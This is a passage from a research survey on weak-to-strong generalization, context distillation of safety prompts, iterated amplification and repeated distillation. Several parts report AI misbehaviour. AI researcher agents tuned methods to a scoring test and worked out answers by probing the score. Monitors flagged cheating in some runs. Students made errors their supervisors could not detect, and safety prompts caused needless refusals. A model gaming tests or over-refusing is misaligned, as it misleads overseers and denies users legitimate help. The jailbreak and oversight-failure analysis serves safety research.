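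Ordinary training penalizes the student whenever it disagrees with its supervisor, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues therefore added a "confidence loss", a term that rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but slightly reduced performance for smaller students. Other remedies were also specific to one task. Passing the labels through models of intermediate size helped in chess, but had little effect on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. PGR on reward modeling rose by 10 to 20 points when the student first trained on the conversations without being told which answers people preferred.

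The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and its student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must share its mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them. The confidence loss worked mainly by reducing this copying further.

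When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, simply fitting the supervisor's labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. This is the ceiling argument again, so the gains depended on the students imitating imperfectly.

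### When disagreement means improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that imperfect imitation guarantees an improvement under certain conditions. Treat each model as a point whose coordinates are its answers to all possible inputs, and let the squared distance between two points be the average squared difference between their answers. Let f be the truth, w the weak teacher and s the student. The theorem has three assumptions:

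- The set of functions the student can learn is convex, so that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it.
- The set contains the truth.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

The student's error then satisfies

‖s − f‖² ≤ ‖w − f‖² − ‖s − w‖².

The last term is the misfit, the amount by which the student still disagrees with its teacher after training. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least that amount.

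The proof starts at s and moves a small fraction t of the way toward f. Convexity keeps the new point in the set, so it cannot be closer to w than s is:

‖(w − s) − t(f − s)‖² ≥ ‖w − s‖².

Expanding the left side and dividing by t gives t‖f − s‖² ≥ 2⟨w − s, f − s⟩, where the angle brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. This holds for every t between 0 and 1, however small, so the average product cannot be positive. Finally, w − f equals (w − s) − (f − s), and squaring it gives

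‖w − f‖² = ‖w − s‖² + ‖s − f‖² − 2⟨w − s, f − s⟩.

The last term, with its minus sign, is zero or positive. Dropping it leaves the inequality.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose the truth is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (3, 4), and the student can learn only points on the horizontal axis. The closest it can get to the teacher is (3, 0). Its squared error is then 9, compared with the teacher's 25, and its misfit with the teacher is 16. The student copies the teacher's horizontal error but not the vertical error, which it cannot represent.

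The same disagreement can also make the student worse. Suppose the teacher, the student and the misfit of 16 stay the same, but the truth is at (0, 4), which is off the axis. The teacher's squared error is then 9 and the student's is 25, because the student has lost something the teacher had right.

A developer who sees only the two models' answers cannot tell these cases apart. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for a similar pair of cases, unlimited unlabeled data does not help to distinguish them, but some correct labels do. In safety training, a student's departures from its teacher are therefore not evidence of improvement until someone independently checks a sample of them. The paper also gives an example in which two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but a student trained on one set has an error of 3 and a student trained on the other has an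 error of 6. The student's error depends on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest errors.

Without the assumptions about the student, misfit gives only a limit on the damage. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, show that the student's squared error is at most

(√teacher's error + √misfit)².

With a teacher error of 25 and a misfit of 16, the student's error could be as high as 81.

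Language models work with probabilities, so a version for KL divergence is more relevant to distillation. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove that, under similar assumptions,

KL(f ‖ s) ≤ KL(f ‖ w) − KL(s ‖ w),

averaged over inputs. This holds for a student trained with reverse KL, whereas standard training on labels uses forward KL. The set of functions that a neural network can learn is rarely convex, so Mulgund and Pabbaraju approximate a convex set by mixing many output layers, for example 100, on top of one model.

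*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumptions about convexity and about the truth being within the student's reach. Its inequality averages over many possible training runs and contains an extra error term, which disappears when the student matches a kind of average of the teachers it could have had, rather than the one it did have. This suggests training on several teachers, so that their individual errors partly cancel. In context distillation, a developer could similarly use many differently worded safety prompts, as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat. This might average out errors caused by one wording, but not errors common to all of them.

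### A student that can copy its teacher

The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had trouble reproducing the mistakes of a much smaller model. A student distilled from a fixed safety prompt can easily reproduce its teacher's mistakes, because it starts as a copy of that teacher. In the two-dimensional example, this student can move anywhere in the plane, so it matches its teacher at (3, 4). The misfit is then zero, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any gain.

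*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that directly imitating a weaker model holds a stronger student back and damages abilities it already has. Its method instead takes the difference between a stronger and a weaker version of another model and applies that difference to the student's own starting point. This resembles extrapolating beyond a prompt.

Limited training data can help a student surpass a teacher of the same capacity. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies this in linear regression. The teacher learned from noisy labels, and the student learned from the teacher's predictions on new inputs. Both used the same kind of model and training rule, and both fitted their training data exactly. With fewer examples than parameters, the student could not reproduce the whole teacher. If it had too few examples,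 it missed much of the real pattern, and if it had too many, it also learned the noise. With a number in between, its error could be lower than the teacher's.

The useful number of examples depends on how noisy the labels are and how the inputs vary, and it can fall into two separate ranges. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in language models, where adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

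Limited data can therefore create misfit even when the student and teacher have equal capacity. But this misfit may not make a model safer. The student in the regression model started with no knowledge of the task, while a student in context distillation starts as the unprompted model. If it sees too few examples, what it fails to learn may be the teacher's caution instead of the teacher's errors.

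The student's other possible advantage is knowledge that the prompt doesn't bring out. Suppose a model can explain, when asked directly, that a coded phrase refers to a poison. With a general safety prompt, it still answers requests that contain the phrase because it doesn't make the connection. Training on thousands of refusals might teach the student to use what it knows about harm more consistently, and it would then refuse a request that its teacher answers.

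One of Burns and colleagues' experiments suggests that training on flawed labels can organize a model's knowledge in this way. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read correct answers from a large model's internal activations, and its accuracy averaged 72%. When they first trained the large model on a weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, close to the 82% the model reached after full training on correct labels. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained model's own answers. The model therefore contained better information than it used in its answers, but the researchers needed correct labels to extract it.

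Another result suggests that a good prompt may draw out most of what a model knows about a task. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correctly labeled examples in the prompt as after training on correct labels. Burns and colleagues caution that the models may have seen similar tasks in their initial training, which would make prompting look more effective than it is on unfamiliar problems.

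### Models that make the same mistakes

A student benefits most from a supervisor whose mistakes differ from its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score based on how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions. In its basic form, the score is

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

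Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the score to use the models' probabilities and to count different wrong answers as disagreement.

They trained 12 pairs of models on 15 of the language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. The supervisors had between 1 and 3 billion parameters and the students between 7 and 9 billion.

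| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

These averages give a PGR of about 46%. The more similar the two models' mistakes were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that relationship reflected the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. After the researchers controlled for this gap, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

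The students drew on both their own knowledge and their supervisor's. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 72% of the time. It was right 42% of the time on questions that the supervisor got right but the student trained on correct labels got wrong.

Although the students in this experiment are called "strong," they started out less accurate than their "weak" supervisors, which had already trained on the task. Context distillation starts similarly, with an unprompted model that is less safe than the prompted one. But a model and its prompted copy have the same knowledge. If the model does not recognize a disguised request as harmful, a general instruction to refuse harmful requests may not help, and the student's own judgment is no better.

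The two versions still behave differently, so their measured similarity could be low. But the student can surpass the teacher only if it is sometimes right where the teacher is wrong. This should be uncommon on harmful requests, since the prompt mostly turns bad answers into good ones. It should be more common on harmless requests, because a safety prompt can cause needless refusals. The student is therefore more likely to improve on its teacher's over-refusal than on its blind spots. Goel and colleagues did not test prompted copies, so this is a prediction from their results.

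Models that make similar mistakes are also worse at judging one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct solutions. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. A developer who filters a teacher's answers with a closely related judge should expect some of the teacher's errors to get through.

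A judge or supervisor from another company may not fully solve this. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

### Weak supervision of safety

Gains in accuracy do not always come with gains in other qualities. *Generalizing Trust* (2025) tested whether a student with 410 million parameters surpassed its 14-million-parameter supervisor in fairness, privacy, and robustness to unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks. Some training runs included a penalty intended to improve the quality being tested.

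| Added penalty | Fairness | Unfamiliar data | Attacks | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supervisor only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Supervisor and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row is the most similar to context distillation, because the developer improves the teacher and relies on imitation to pass the improvement on. In that row, the student surpassed its supervisor in only one of the four qualities. It surpassed its supervisor in three when it had its own penalty, but that penalty gave it information beyond the supervisor's labels. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

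*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined where a student goes wrong when it learns harmlessness from a weak supervisor. The researchers trained models to choose the less harmful of two answers, then repeated the training with a competing goal. In one version, the student also learned from examples of helpfulness. In another, training directly rewarded it for leaning toward the harmful answer. The competing goals caused new mistakes, and the researchers asked whether the supervisor could have noticed them.

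They counted a model as knowing an example if it gave the correct choice a probability above 75%. Their "deception score" is the share of the new mistakes that fall on examples the strong model knows and the weak one does not. They found such mistakes in almost all their experiments, and the score rose with the capability gap between the two models. Training through an intermediate model reduced the score only partly.

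A student that made mistakes at random would also have a positive score, and the score would be higher the more the student knew that its supervisor did not, so the score does not show that the student was misleading anyone on purpose. But the result does show that the knowledge a student uses to correct its supervisor's errors also lets it make errors the supervisor cannot detect. When the teacher is the student's own prompted copy, there should be few examples that only one of them knows, which limits both the benefit and the risk.

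Osooli and colleagues looked for a warning sign of such hidden errors. They compared four combinations of supervised training and reinforcement learning on two collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. They measured how many of the student's errors occurred when the student was confident and its supervisor was unsure. Of the quantities they compared, the variance of the student's scores (how widely they spread) was most closely associated with these errors. Developers can measure this variance without correct labels, so it could be a convenient signal for when to look more closely, but the association does not establish that high variance causes the errors.

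### Better methods and AI researchers

Recent methods recover much more of the gap by estimating which of the supervisor's labels are correct. *Trust Functions* (2026) does this using the supervisor's internal activations, then trains the student only on the labels most likely to be right. The paper describes the resulting weak-to-strong generalization as nearly lossless.

AI systems found some of the most effective methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model with a weak supervisor. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The AI researchers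 reached 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

Several of their methods combined the supervisor's labels with information from inside the student. One, with a PGR of 93%, searched the student's activations, without labels, for a direction that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones. It then gave more weight to training examples where this direction and the supervisor's labels agreed. It also rewarded the student for confident choices that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Another method, with a PGR of 75%, kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped similar texts.

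These results support the view that the gain comes from what the student already knows. The same approach could in principle help a student surpass the prompted version of itself, by using signs of harm in its activations that do not affect the prompted model's answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues did not try this.

The methods also depended on the conditions in which the AI researchers found them. The best one carried over to mathematics and programming data, but a second worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, it improved results by half a point, within the margin of error. The AI researchers could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. Some worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score.

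A later study at Anthropic addressed safety directly, though without a weak supervisor. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 design training methods to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in small models. The rules prohibited training the small models on answers from Claude or any larger model. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The figure was 67% for jailbreaks and 26% for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

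For each behavior, the best methods also improved results on a further test that the AI researchers never saw. They outperformed proposals from 28 human safety researchers on average, although the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Monitors found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

A small model can therefore become much safer without imitating a stronger model's answers. But the AI researchers used test scores to learn which methods worked, and that information did not come from the small model. Chen and colleagues also measured improvement against the original model without a safety prompt, so their results do not show how the trained models compare with prompted ones.

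## Would iterated amplification remove errors or compound them?

Iterated amplification could remove errors or compound them. In this method, proposed by Paul Christiano, several copies of a model work on a question together, a new model learns to imitate the group's answer, and the cycle repeats with the new model. Voting among the copies removes errors that they make independently, but not errors that they share, and a task with many steps gives the copies more chances to go wrong. The new model only has to come close to the group it imitates, not outperform it, because several copies of the new model then make up a better teacher for the next round.

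### The cycle, and its smallest case

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for the amplified system, which is a human who answers a question with access to a model M. Each round has four steps.

1. A trusted person receives a hard question and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into one.
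4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without the intermediate steps.

The first three steps are amplification and the last is distillation. For example, if a city has to choose between two transit plans, the copies could estimate costs, list risks and work out which neighborhoods would gain. The person would then decide how much each matters. Christiano intended the method for questions like this, where nobody can reliably judge a finished answer.

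A safety prompt is the simplest case of amplification. One copy of the model answers one question, and the person contributes only a text C written in advance, so Amp(M) answers a request x with M(C, x). Training M to imitate Amp(M) is context distillation. A second round would give the student the same prompt and distill again, which helps only if the prompt still improves the student's answers.

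### The 2018 experiments

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the cycle on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, a rule moved each of 64 items to a new position, and the model had to predict where an item would be after many moves. A short program replaced the trusted person. To find an item's position after 32 moves, the program queried the model for its position after 16, then queried it again for the position 16 moves later. The program could look up single moves itself.

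At first the model answered at random, but the program could work out two or three moves from lookups alone. Once the model had learned to copy those answers, the program could use the model's answers to work out longer sequences. The other puzzles included finding the shortest path through a network and evaluating a long chain of definitions.

The models learned all five puzzles nearly as fast as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. A second model learned to imitate the splitting program, so the researchers called the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

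The student was always less accurate than the amplified teacher it was imitating, as the ceiling argument predicts, but it kept improving because the teacher did. The student's errors also made the teacher less accurate. At each level of difficulty, the teacher was slightly less accurate than the student was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from the student to produce one of its own. The program limited this effect by returning a question mark when the student's answers were inconsistent.

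These experiments are weak evidence about safety because the program never split a question wrongly, its lookups were always correct, and nobody was trying to make the system fail. Christiano and colleagues add that the results don't show whether people can split up real problems this way.

A later independent project, which Christiano funded, used the same setup but made the teacher fail some of the time. On easy puzzles, a tiny student became more reliable than its teacher. This would make sense if the failures were random, because a student that gives its most likely answer drops a teacher's occasional mistakes.

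### What voting can and cannot fix

Splitting up a task makes the result less reliable unless something catches the errors. Suppose an answer depends on ten copies of a model, each with a 1% chance of making an error that spoils it. The group then fails 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6% of the time. If a student imitates the group perfectly and ten copies of that student form the next group, the failure rate rises to 63%, and after one more round it is nearly 100%.

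In 2016, Christiano proposed countering this with reliability amplification, which means building a system that fails less often than the copies inside it. In his simplest version, three copies discuss a decision, each proposes an action, and they vote. If the copies fail independently with probability p and the majority always gets its way, the vote fails with probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If each copy fails 10% of the time, the vote therefore fails 2.8% of the time. Suppose each distillation then adds one percentage point of error. The table compares copies that fail independently with copies that all fail on the same requests and also share any new errors from distillation.

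| Student's failure rate | Independent failures | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 3.8% | 11% |
| After round 2 | 1.4% | 12% |
| After round 3 | 1.1% | 13% |

The failure rate settles near 1% when failures are independent, and almost all the remaining failures come from the distillation step. When failures are shared, voting doesn't help and distillation errors accumulate.

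Voting can also increase the failure rate. If each copy fails on a request 60% of the time, the vote fails 65% of the time, and repeated rounds would push the student toward failing every time. Like choosing a teacher's most likely answer, voting removes random errors but reinforces systematic ones.

A full cycle would both split up tasks and vote. Suppose each answer needs ten parts and three copies vote on every part.

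| Round | No vote, perfect imitation | Vote, imitation adds 0.5 points | Vote, imitation adds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| 14 | 100% | 0.6% | 53% |

The system is stable with half a percentage point of added error, but with a full point the failure rate rises slowly for ten rounds and then sharply. A developer who stopped testing after five rounds would see a failure rate of 2% and no sign of the later jump. Christiano's analysis has the same form. If voting reduces a small error rate ε to something proportional to ε², and splitting multiplies it by a constant, the two together reduce the error rate once ε is small enough. But he noted that the learning procedure limits how low the error rate can go.

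Voting can work less well than this arithmetic suggests, because a question can have many good answers. In Christiano's example, a model picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. If the copies can't recognize each other's good answers, voting can't bring the failure rate below 1%. This is less of a problem for safety, since copies that word their refusals differently can still vote on whether to refuse. Christiano also assumed that the copies are about equally capable, because a bad copy much smarter than the others could talk them into a poor choice.

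Independence is the hardest condition to meet. According to *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a system called MAKER completed a million steps without an error by voting across independent samples. But MAKER had exact, rule-based checks. When language models do the checking, the main obstacle is their correlated mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that even models from different companies share mistakes, and copies of a single model should share far more.

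### Jailbreaks as shared failures

An attacker chooses a jailbreak because the model fails on it. If the jailbreak works nearly every time on one copy, it works on all three, and the vote fails. Distillation doesn't help either. Christiano observed that an input that makes a person behave badly will also make a good imitation of that person behave badly, and the same holds for a student that imitates a prompted model.

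He therefore treated attacks as a separate problem, which he called security amplification. It aims to make bad inputs harder to find, however common they are. If each round doubled the work an attacker must do to find one, a moderately secure model could become very secure after enough rounds.

His suggested method, meta-execution, keeps any one copy from seeing the whole input. If a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire", a separate copy could handle each word, while another received only the information that the sentence denies that someone is doing something. The system might then understand the sentence although no copy had read the phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase when communicating with each other, and the copies could make this harder by randomly varying their wording.

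Misleading arguments are harder to handle, because some copy eventually has to judge whether the argument holds. Christiano proposed checking each step separately and then an outline of the whole, but an argument that looked convincing at every level would still pass. He later added that meta-execution cannot work on its own, although he still considered the basic approach plausible. Even a working version would remove only the weaknesses inherited from the original decision-maker and leave those that training introduces.

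Splitting up a request can also hide the harm in it. A plan to poison someone might break down into questions about chemistry, shopping and dosage, each of which a copy could reasonably answer. To recognize the plan, a copy would have to read the whole request, which would expose it to the jailbreak.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out his doubts about the proposal in 2018, and Christiano answered them point by point.

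Yudkowsky objected that a system made of safe parts may not itself be safe. He imagined good people carrying out the individual steps of a computer program that none of them understands. Their goodness has no effect on what the program does, because nobody can tell whether it is doing harm. Similarly, if a large group of copies of a model solves a problem that is beyond any one of them, their good intentions may not prevent harm.

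Christiano agreed that safety doesn't automatically carry over from the parts to the whole. He argued that dangerous behavior comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as searching for whatever wins approval. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't optimize in these ways and combine them without introducing such optimization. He accepted that if the combined agents did begin such a search, the method would have failed. He thought the real disagreement was about how far difficult thinking can be split into simple pieces, and he wanted experiments to settle it.

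Yudkowsky also asked how quickly safety is lost when imitation is inexact. That depends more on the kind of error than on its size. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would be equally trustworthy, which he considered the most promising part of the idea. A copy that was the same person but slightly less intelligent would probably be fine too. But a copy that merely seems human to a human judge could have any flaw the judge can't detect.

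Christiano replied that he did not expect perfect imitation or rely on it. He wanted imperfect students to fail by being less capable, not by pursuing the wrong goal. To ensure this, an amplified overseer, smarter than the student, would inspect how the student reaches its answers, and other techniques would search for inputs that might make the student behave badly. He described both as hard, unsolved problems.

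Later theory gives each of them some support. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) restates a classical result about off-policy training. If a student errs with probability ε at each step, its total loss over H steps can grow in proportion to H²ε, so a task ten times as long can produce up to a hundred times the loss. The paper's remedy is on-policy training, in which the teacher corrects the first error in each of the student's own attempts.

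Christiano's reply also depends on the overseer staying more capable than the student. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models what happens when it doesn't, using chains in which each overseer supervises a stronger system. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeds less than 52% of the time when the final system is 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, and even less often as the gap widens. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage would score about 91%.

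Yudkowsky compared iterated amplification with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which also improved by imitating a slower, amplified version of itself. But the rules of Go determined who had won. Without an outside measure like that, he argued, a system that amplifies itself can only move toward whatever it would conclude after thinking for longer. Christiano agreed, but expected that people would reach good answers if they could think for long enough. A language model with a safety prompt might not, even if it could think for just as long.

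### Constitutional AI as a single round

*Constitutional AI* describes an experiment close to one round of the cycle, with written principles in place of the trusted person. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. For each prompt, the model wrote an answer, then criticized and rewrote it four times, each time using one of 16 principles picked at random. In one example, the model first explained how to shoplift, then in its first revision called stealing unethical and suggested food banks.

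A pretrained model then learned from a mix of these revisions and ordinary helpful answers. This is the distillation step, although the student did not start as an exact copy of its teacher.

A preference model trained on human judgments scored each revision as less harmful but also less helpful than the one before. Most of the visible improvement came from the first revision. The critiques were often inaccurate, and large models revised about as well without them. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model to remove harmful content rather than from correctly diagnosing what was wrong.

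In human comparisons, the student was less harmful than the helpful model but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of harm. The main results don't compare it with the critique-and-revision process that produced its training data, so they don't show that the student was less harmful than its teacher. It probably wasn't at this stage, because it learned from all four revisions, including the earlier, more harmful ones.

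The next stage used AI feedback. The student wrote two answers to each request, and a model chose the better one according to a principle. These choices replaced human judgments of harm in an otherwise ordinary round of RLHF. The resulting model was clearly less harmful than both the earlier student and the models trained on human judgments. Part of its lead over those models may reflect the instructions given to the human judges who compared them. These judges were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older models had learned from data that rewarded evasion.

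Choosing between answers adds information that imitation lacks, so this stage could have let the student surpass the critique-and-revision process. The main results don't compare the two either. Training for too long also led the model to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison in *Reflect*. They put 12 principles in GPT-4.1-mini's prompt and had it rate its own answers on each one. If any rating was too low, the model criticized and rewrote the answer. The student trained on 1,664 of the resulting answers, with the principles still in the prompt for half of them. GPT-4.1 scored each system from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the principles.

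| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | 1.68 |
| Principles in the prompt | 4.55 |
| Prompt, self-rating, critique and revision | 4.65 |
| Student, no prompt | 4.60 |

The student scored between the plain prompt and the full process, 0.05 points from each. The two prompted scores have margins of error of 0.02 to 0.03, but the student's score is reported without one, so its lead over the plain prompt is uncertain. The result fits iterated amplification, which predicts that a student will fall slightly short of its amplified teacher but can still outperform the plain prompt. The scores measure obedience more than safety, because the researchers deliberately chose unusual principles, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context.

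The full process also broke the principles less often than the prompt did, in 3.5% of judgments instead of 7.7%, but it used five times as many tokens. Bell and colleagues do not report how often the student broke the principles, so it is unclear whether distillation preserved this improvement.

The difference between training methods was much larger than these small gaps. Another student, trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, scored only 1.70. Both answers in each pair came from a model that already had the principles in its prompt, so the contrast may have taught the student little about the principles. The DPO run also used a much lower learning rate.

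### Starting a second round

Bell and colleagues then put their trained students through the critique-and-revision process, which is the amplification step of a second round. The resulting answers could be worse than those the original model produced through the same process. The researchers suggest that the students had learned to sound as if they were following the principles, sometimes by naming them. The self-rating step may then have passed bad answers that it would otherwise have sent back for revision. If so, distillation weakened the check that the next round relied on and turned visible errors into shared, hidden ones.

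More revision within a round does not always help either. With the 12 unusual principles, another critique-and-revision method reduced violations to 1.8% after one cycle and 1.4% after several, using 28 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. With simple principles of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the model already followed, one cycle of the same method raised violations from 0.27% to 0.60%. These rates represent only a few answers, so chance could explain the rise, but it could also be that revision had few violations to fix and introduced new ones.

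Even one round may damage a small model. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, training it on about 10,000 revised conversations. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites the result as a case of model collapse, in which training a model on its own text degrades its output.

Another way to repeat amplification is to let a model rewrite its own instructions, with no distillation in between. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly revised its guiding prompt without settling on a better one. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in each version, even when nothing had gone wrong with the previous one.

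A process that converges is not necessarily safe. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (2025) proposes having a model filter its own training data according to a set of principles, training a new model on what remains, and repeating the cycle. According to a preliminary analysis, the process must converge to a point where the model approves of the data that produced it. But a model with a blind spot could approve of data that shares it. The paper leaves the experiment to others.

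Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested repeated imitation without amplification. They gave each initial model one of seven traits, such as sycophancy or general misalignment, and trained each new model on its predecessor's answers. They followed one trait for 20 cycles and found that, with enough data, it persisted without growing stronger. In a version using free-form documents, traits grew substantially in only 12 of 270 trials. Imitation alone therefore mostly preserved a fault or let it fade.

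The traits did grow under repeated DPO. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's model and trained it to prefer its own answers to the original model's. This pushed the model further in the same direction each time, much like extrapolating beyond a prompt. Some runs ended with an extreme version of the trait. When Roe and colleagues restarted each cycle from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared.

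## What happens when the distillation is repeated?

Repeated distillation can make a student much better than its first teacher, but it can also turn a model that refuses most harmful requests into one that answers nearly all of them. In both cases, the developer puts the extra text back into the trained student's context, uses the result as the new teacher, and trains again. In the experiments so far, repetition helped when the text showed the model what to do and the teacher changed slowly. It did harm when the text had nothing to do with the desired behavior. Even in the helpful runs, the model often lost some of its other abilities.

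### A target that moves

A developer can refresh the teacher all at once, by copying the student's parameters into it every so many steps, or gradually. In the gradual version, the teacher's parameters θ* move a little toward the student's parameters θ after every step:

θ*(new) = (1 − α)·θ*(old) + α·θ.

When the coupling rate α is 0, the teacher is frozen, and when it is 1, the teacher is always the current student with the extra text in its context. At rates in between, the share of the teacher's original parameters shrinks with each step. It falls to half after 34 steps at a rate of 0.02, but after fewer than three steps at a rate of 0.25.

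The extra text can move the student only so far when the teacher is frozen, but updating the teacher removes that limit. As an invented example, suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" once in 1,000 times, and some text in its context multiplies the odds of that opening by 1.1. Suppose also that each round of training makes the student match the teacher exactly.

| Rounds of training | "Sure", frozen teacher | "Sure", updated teacher |
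|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 25 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.11% | 11% |
| 75 | 0.11% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.11% | 93% |

The same arithmetic can make a model safer. If a safety prompt multiplies the odds of refusal by six, two rounds of distillation multiply them by 36. Extrapolating beyond the prompt with a = 1 does the same in one round. Real training is less regular, because the prompt's effect can grow, shrink or reverse as the model changes.

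### A safer student that reasons worse

Liu and colleagues, who developed EOPSA, compared a frozen teacher with a refreshed one on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They switched off the parts of EOPSA that select tokens and limit the length of answers, so the student imitated every token. In the refreshed run, they replaced the teacher with the current student every 100 steps and again gave the new teacher a note on whether each request was harmful.

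| Test | Frozen teacher | Refreshed teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Defense rate, average of four tests | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| Defense rate on WildJailbreak | 74.0% | 85.2% |
| Reasoning, average of four tests | 60.5% | 55.4% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 84.6% | 76.2% |

The initial teacher's defense rate was probably about 81%, by the earlier estimate, so the student with the frozen teacher ended close to that rate and the student with the refreshed teacher ended about ten points above it. The run with the frozen teacher lasted 200 steps. If the run with the refreshed teacher was equally long, a single refresh at step 100 produced the whole difference between the two students.

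Refreshing the teacher made the model safer but considerably hurt its reasoning. With a frozen teacher, the full EOPSA method reached a defense rate of 91.2% and a reasoning score of 61.7%. Liu and colleagues suggest that refreshing the teacher amplifies its drift away from the original model when the student imitates every token. They did not try refreshing the teacher while training only on the selected tokens. They also do not report over-refusal for the refreshed run, so some of the added safety could come from refusing harmless requests.

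### Slow teachers and fast ones

Studies outside safety research disagree about whether a moving teacher is better than a frozen one. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 1,200 training runs, using Qwen2.5-7B and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on five tasks, including chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The teacher saw a worked solution to each problem, and its coupling rate was 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 or 0.25. The table shows the median percentage-point change across all tasks, relative to a frozen teacher. General ability is the average of five standard tests.

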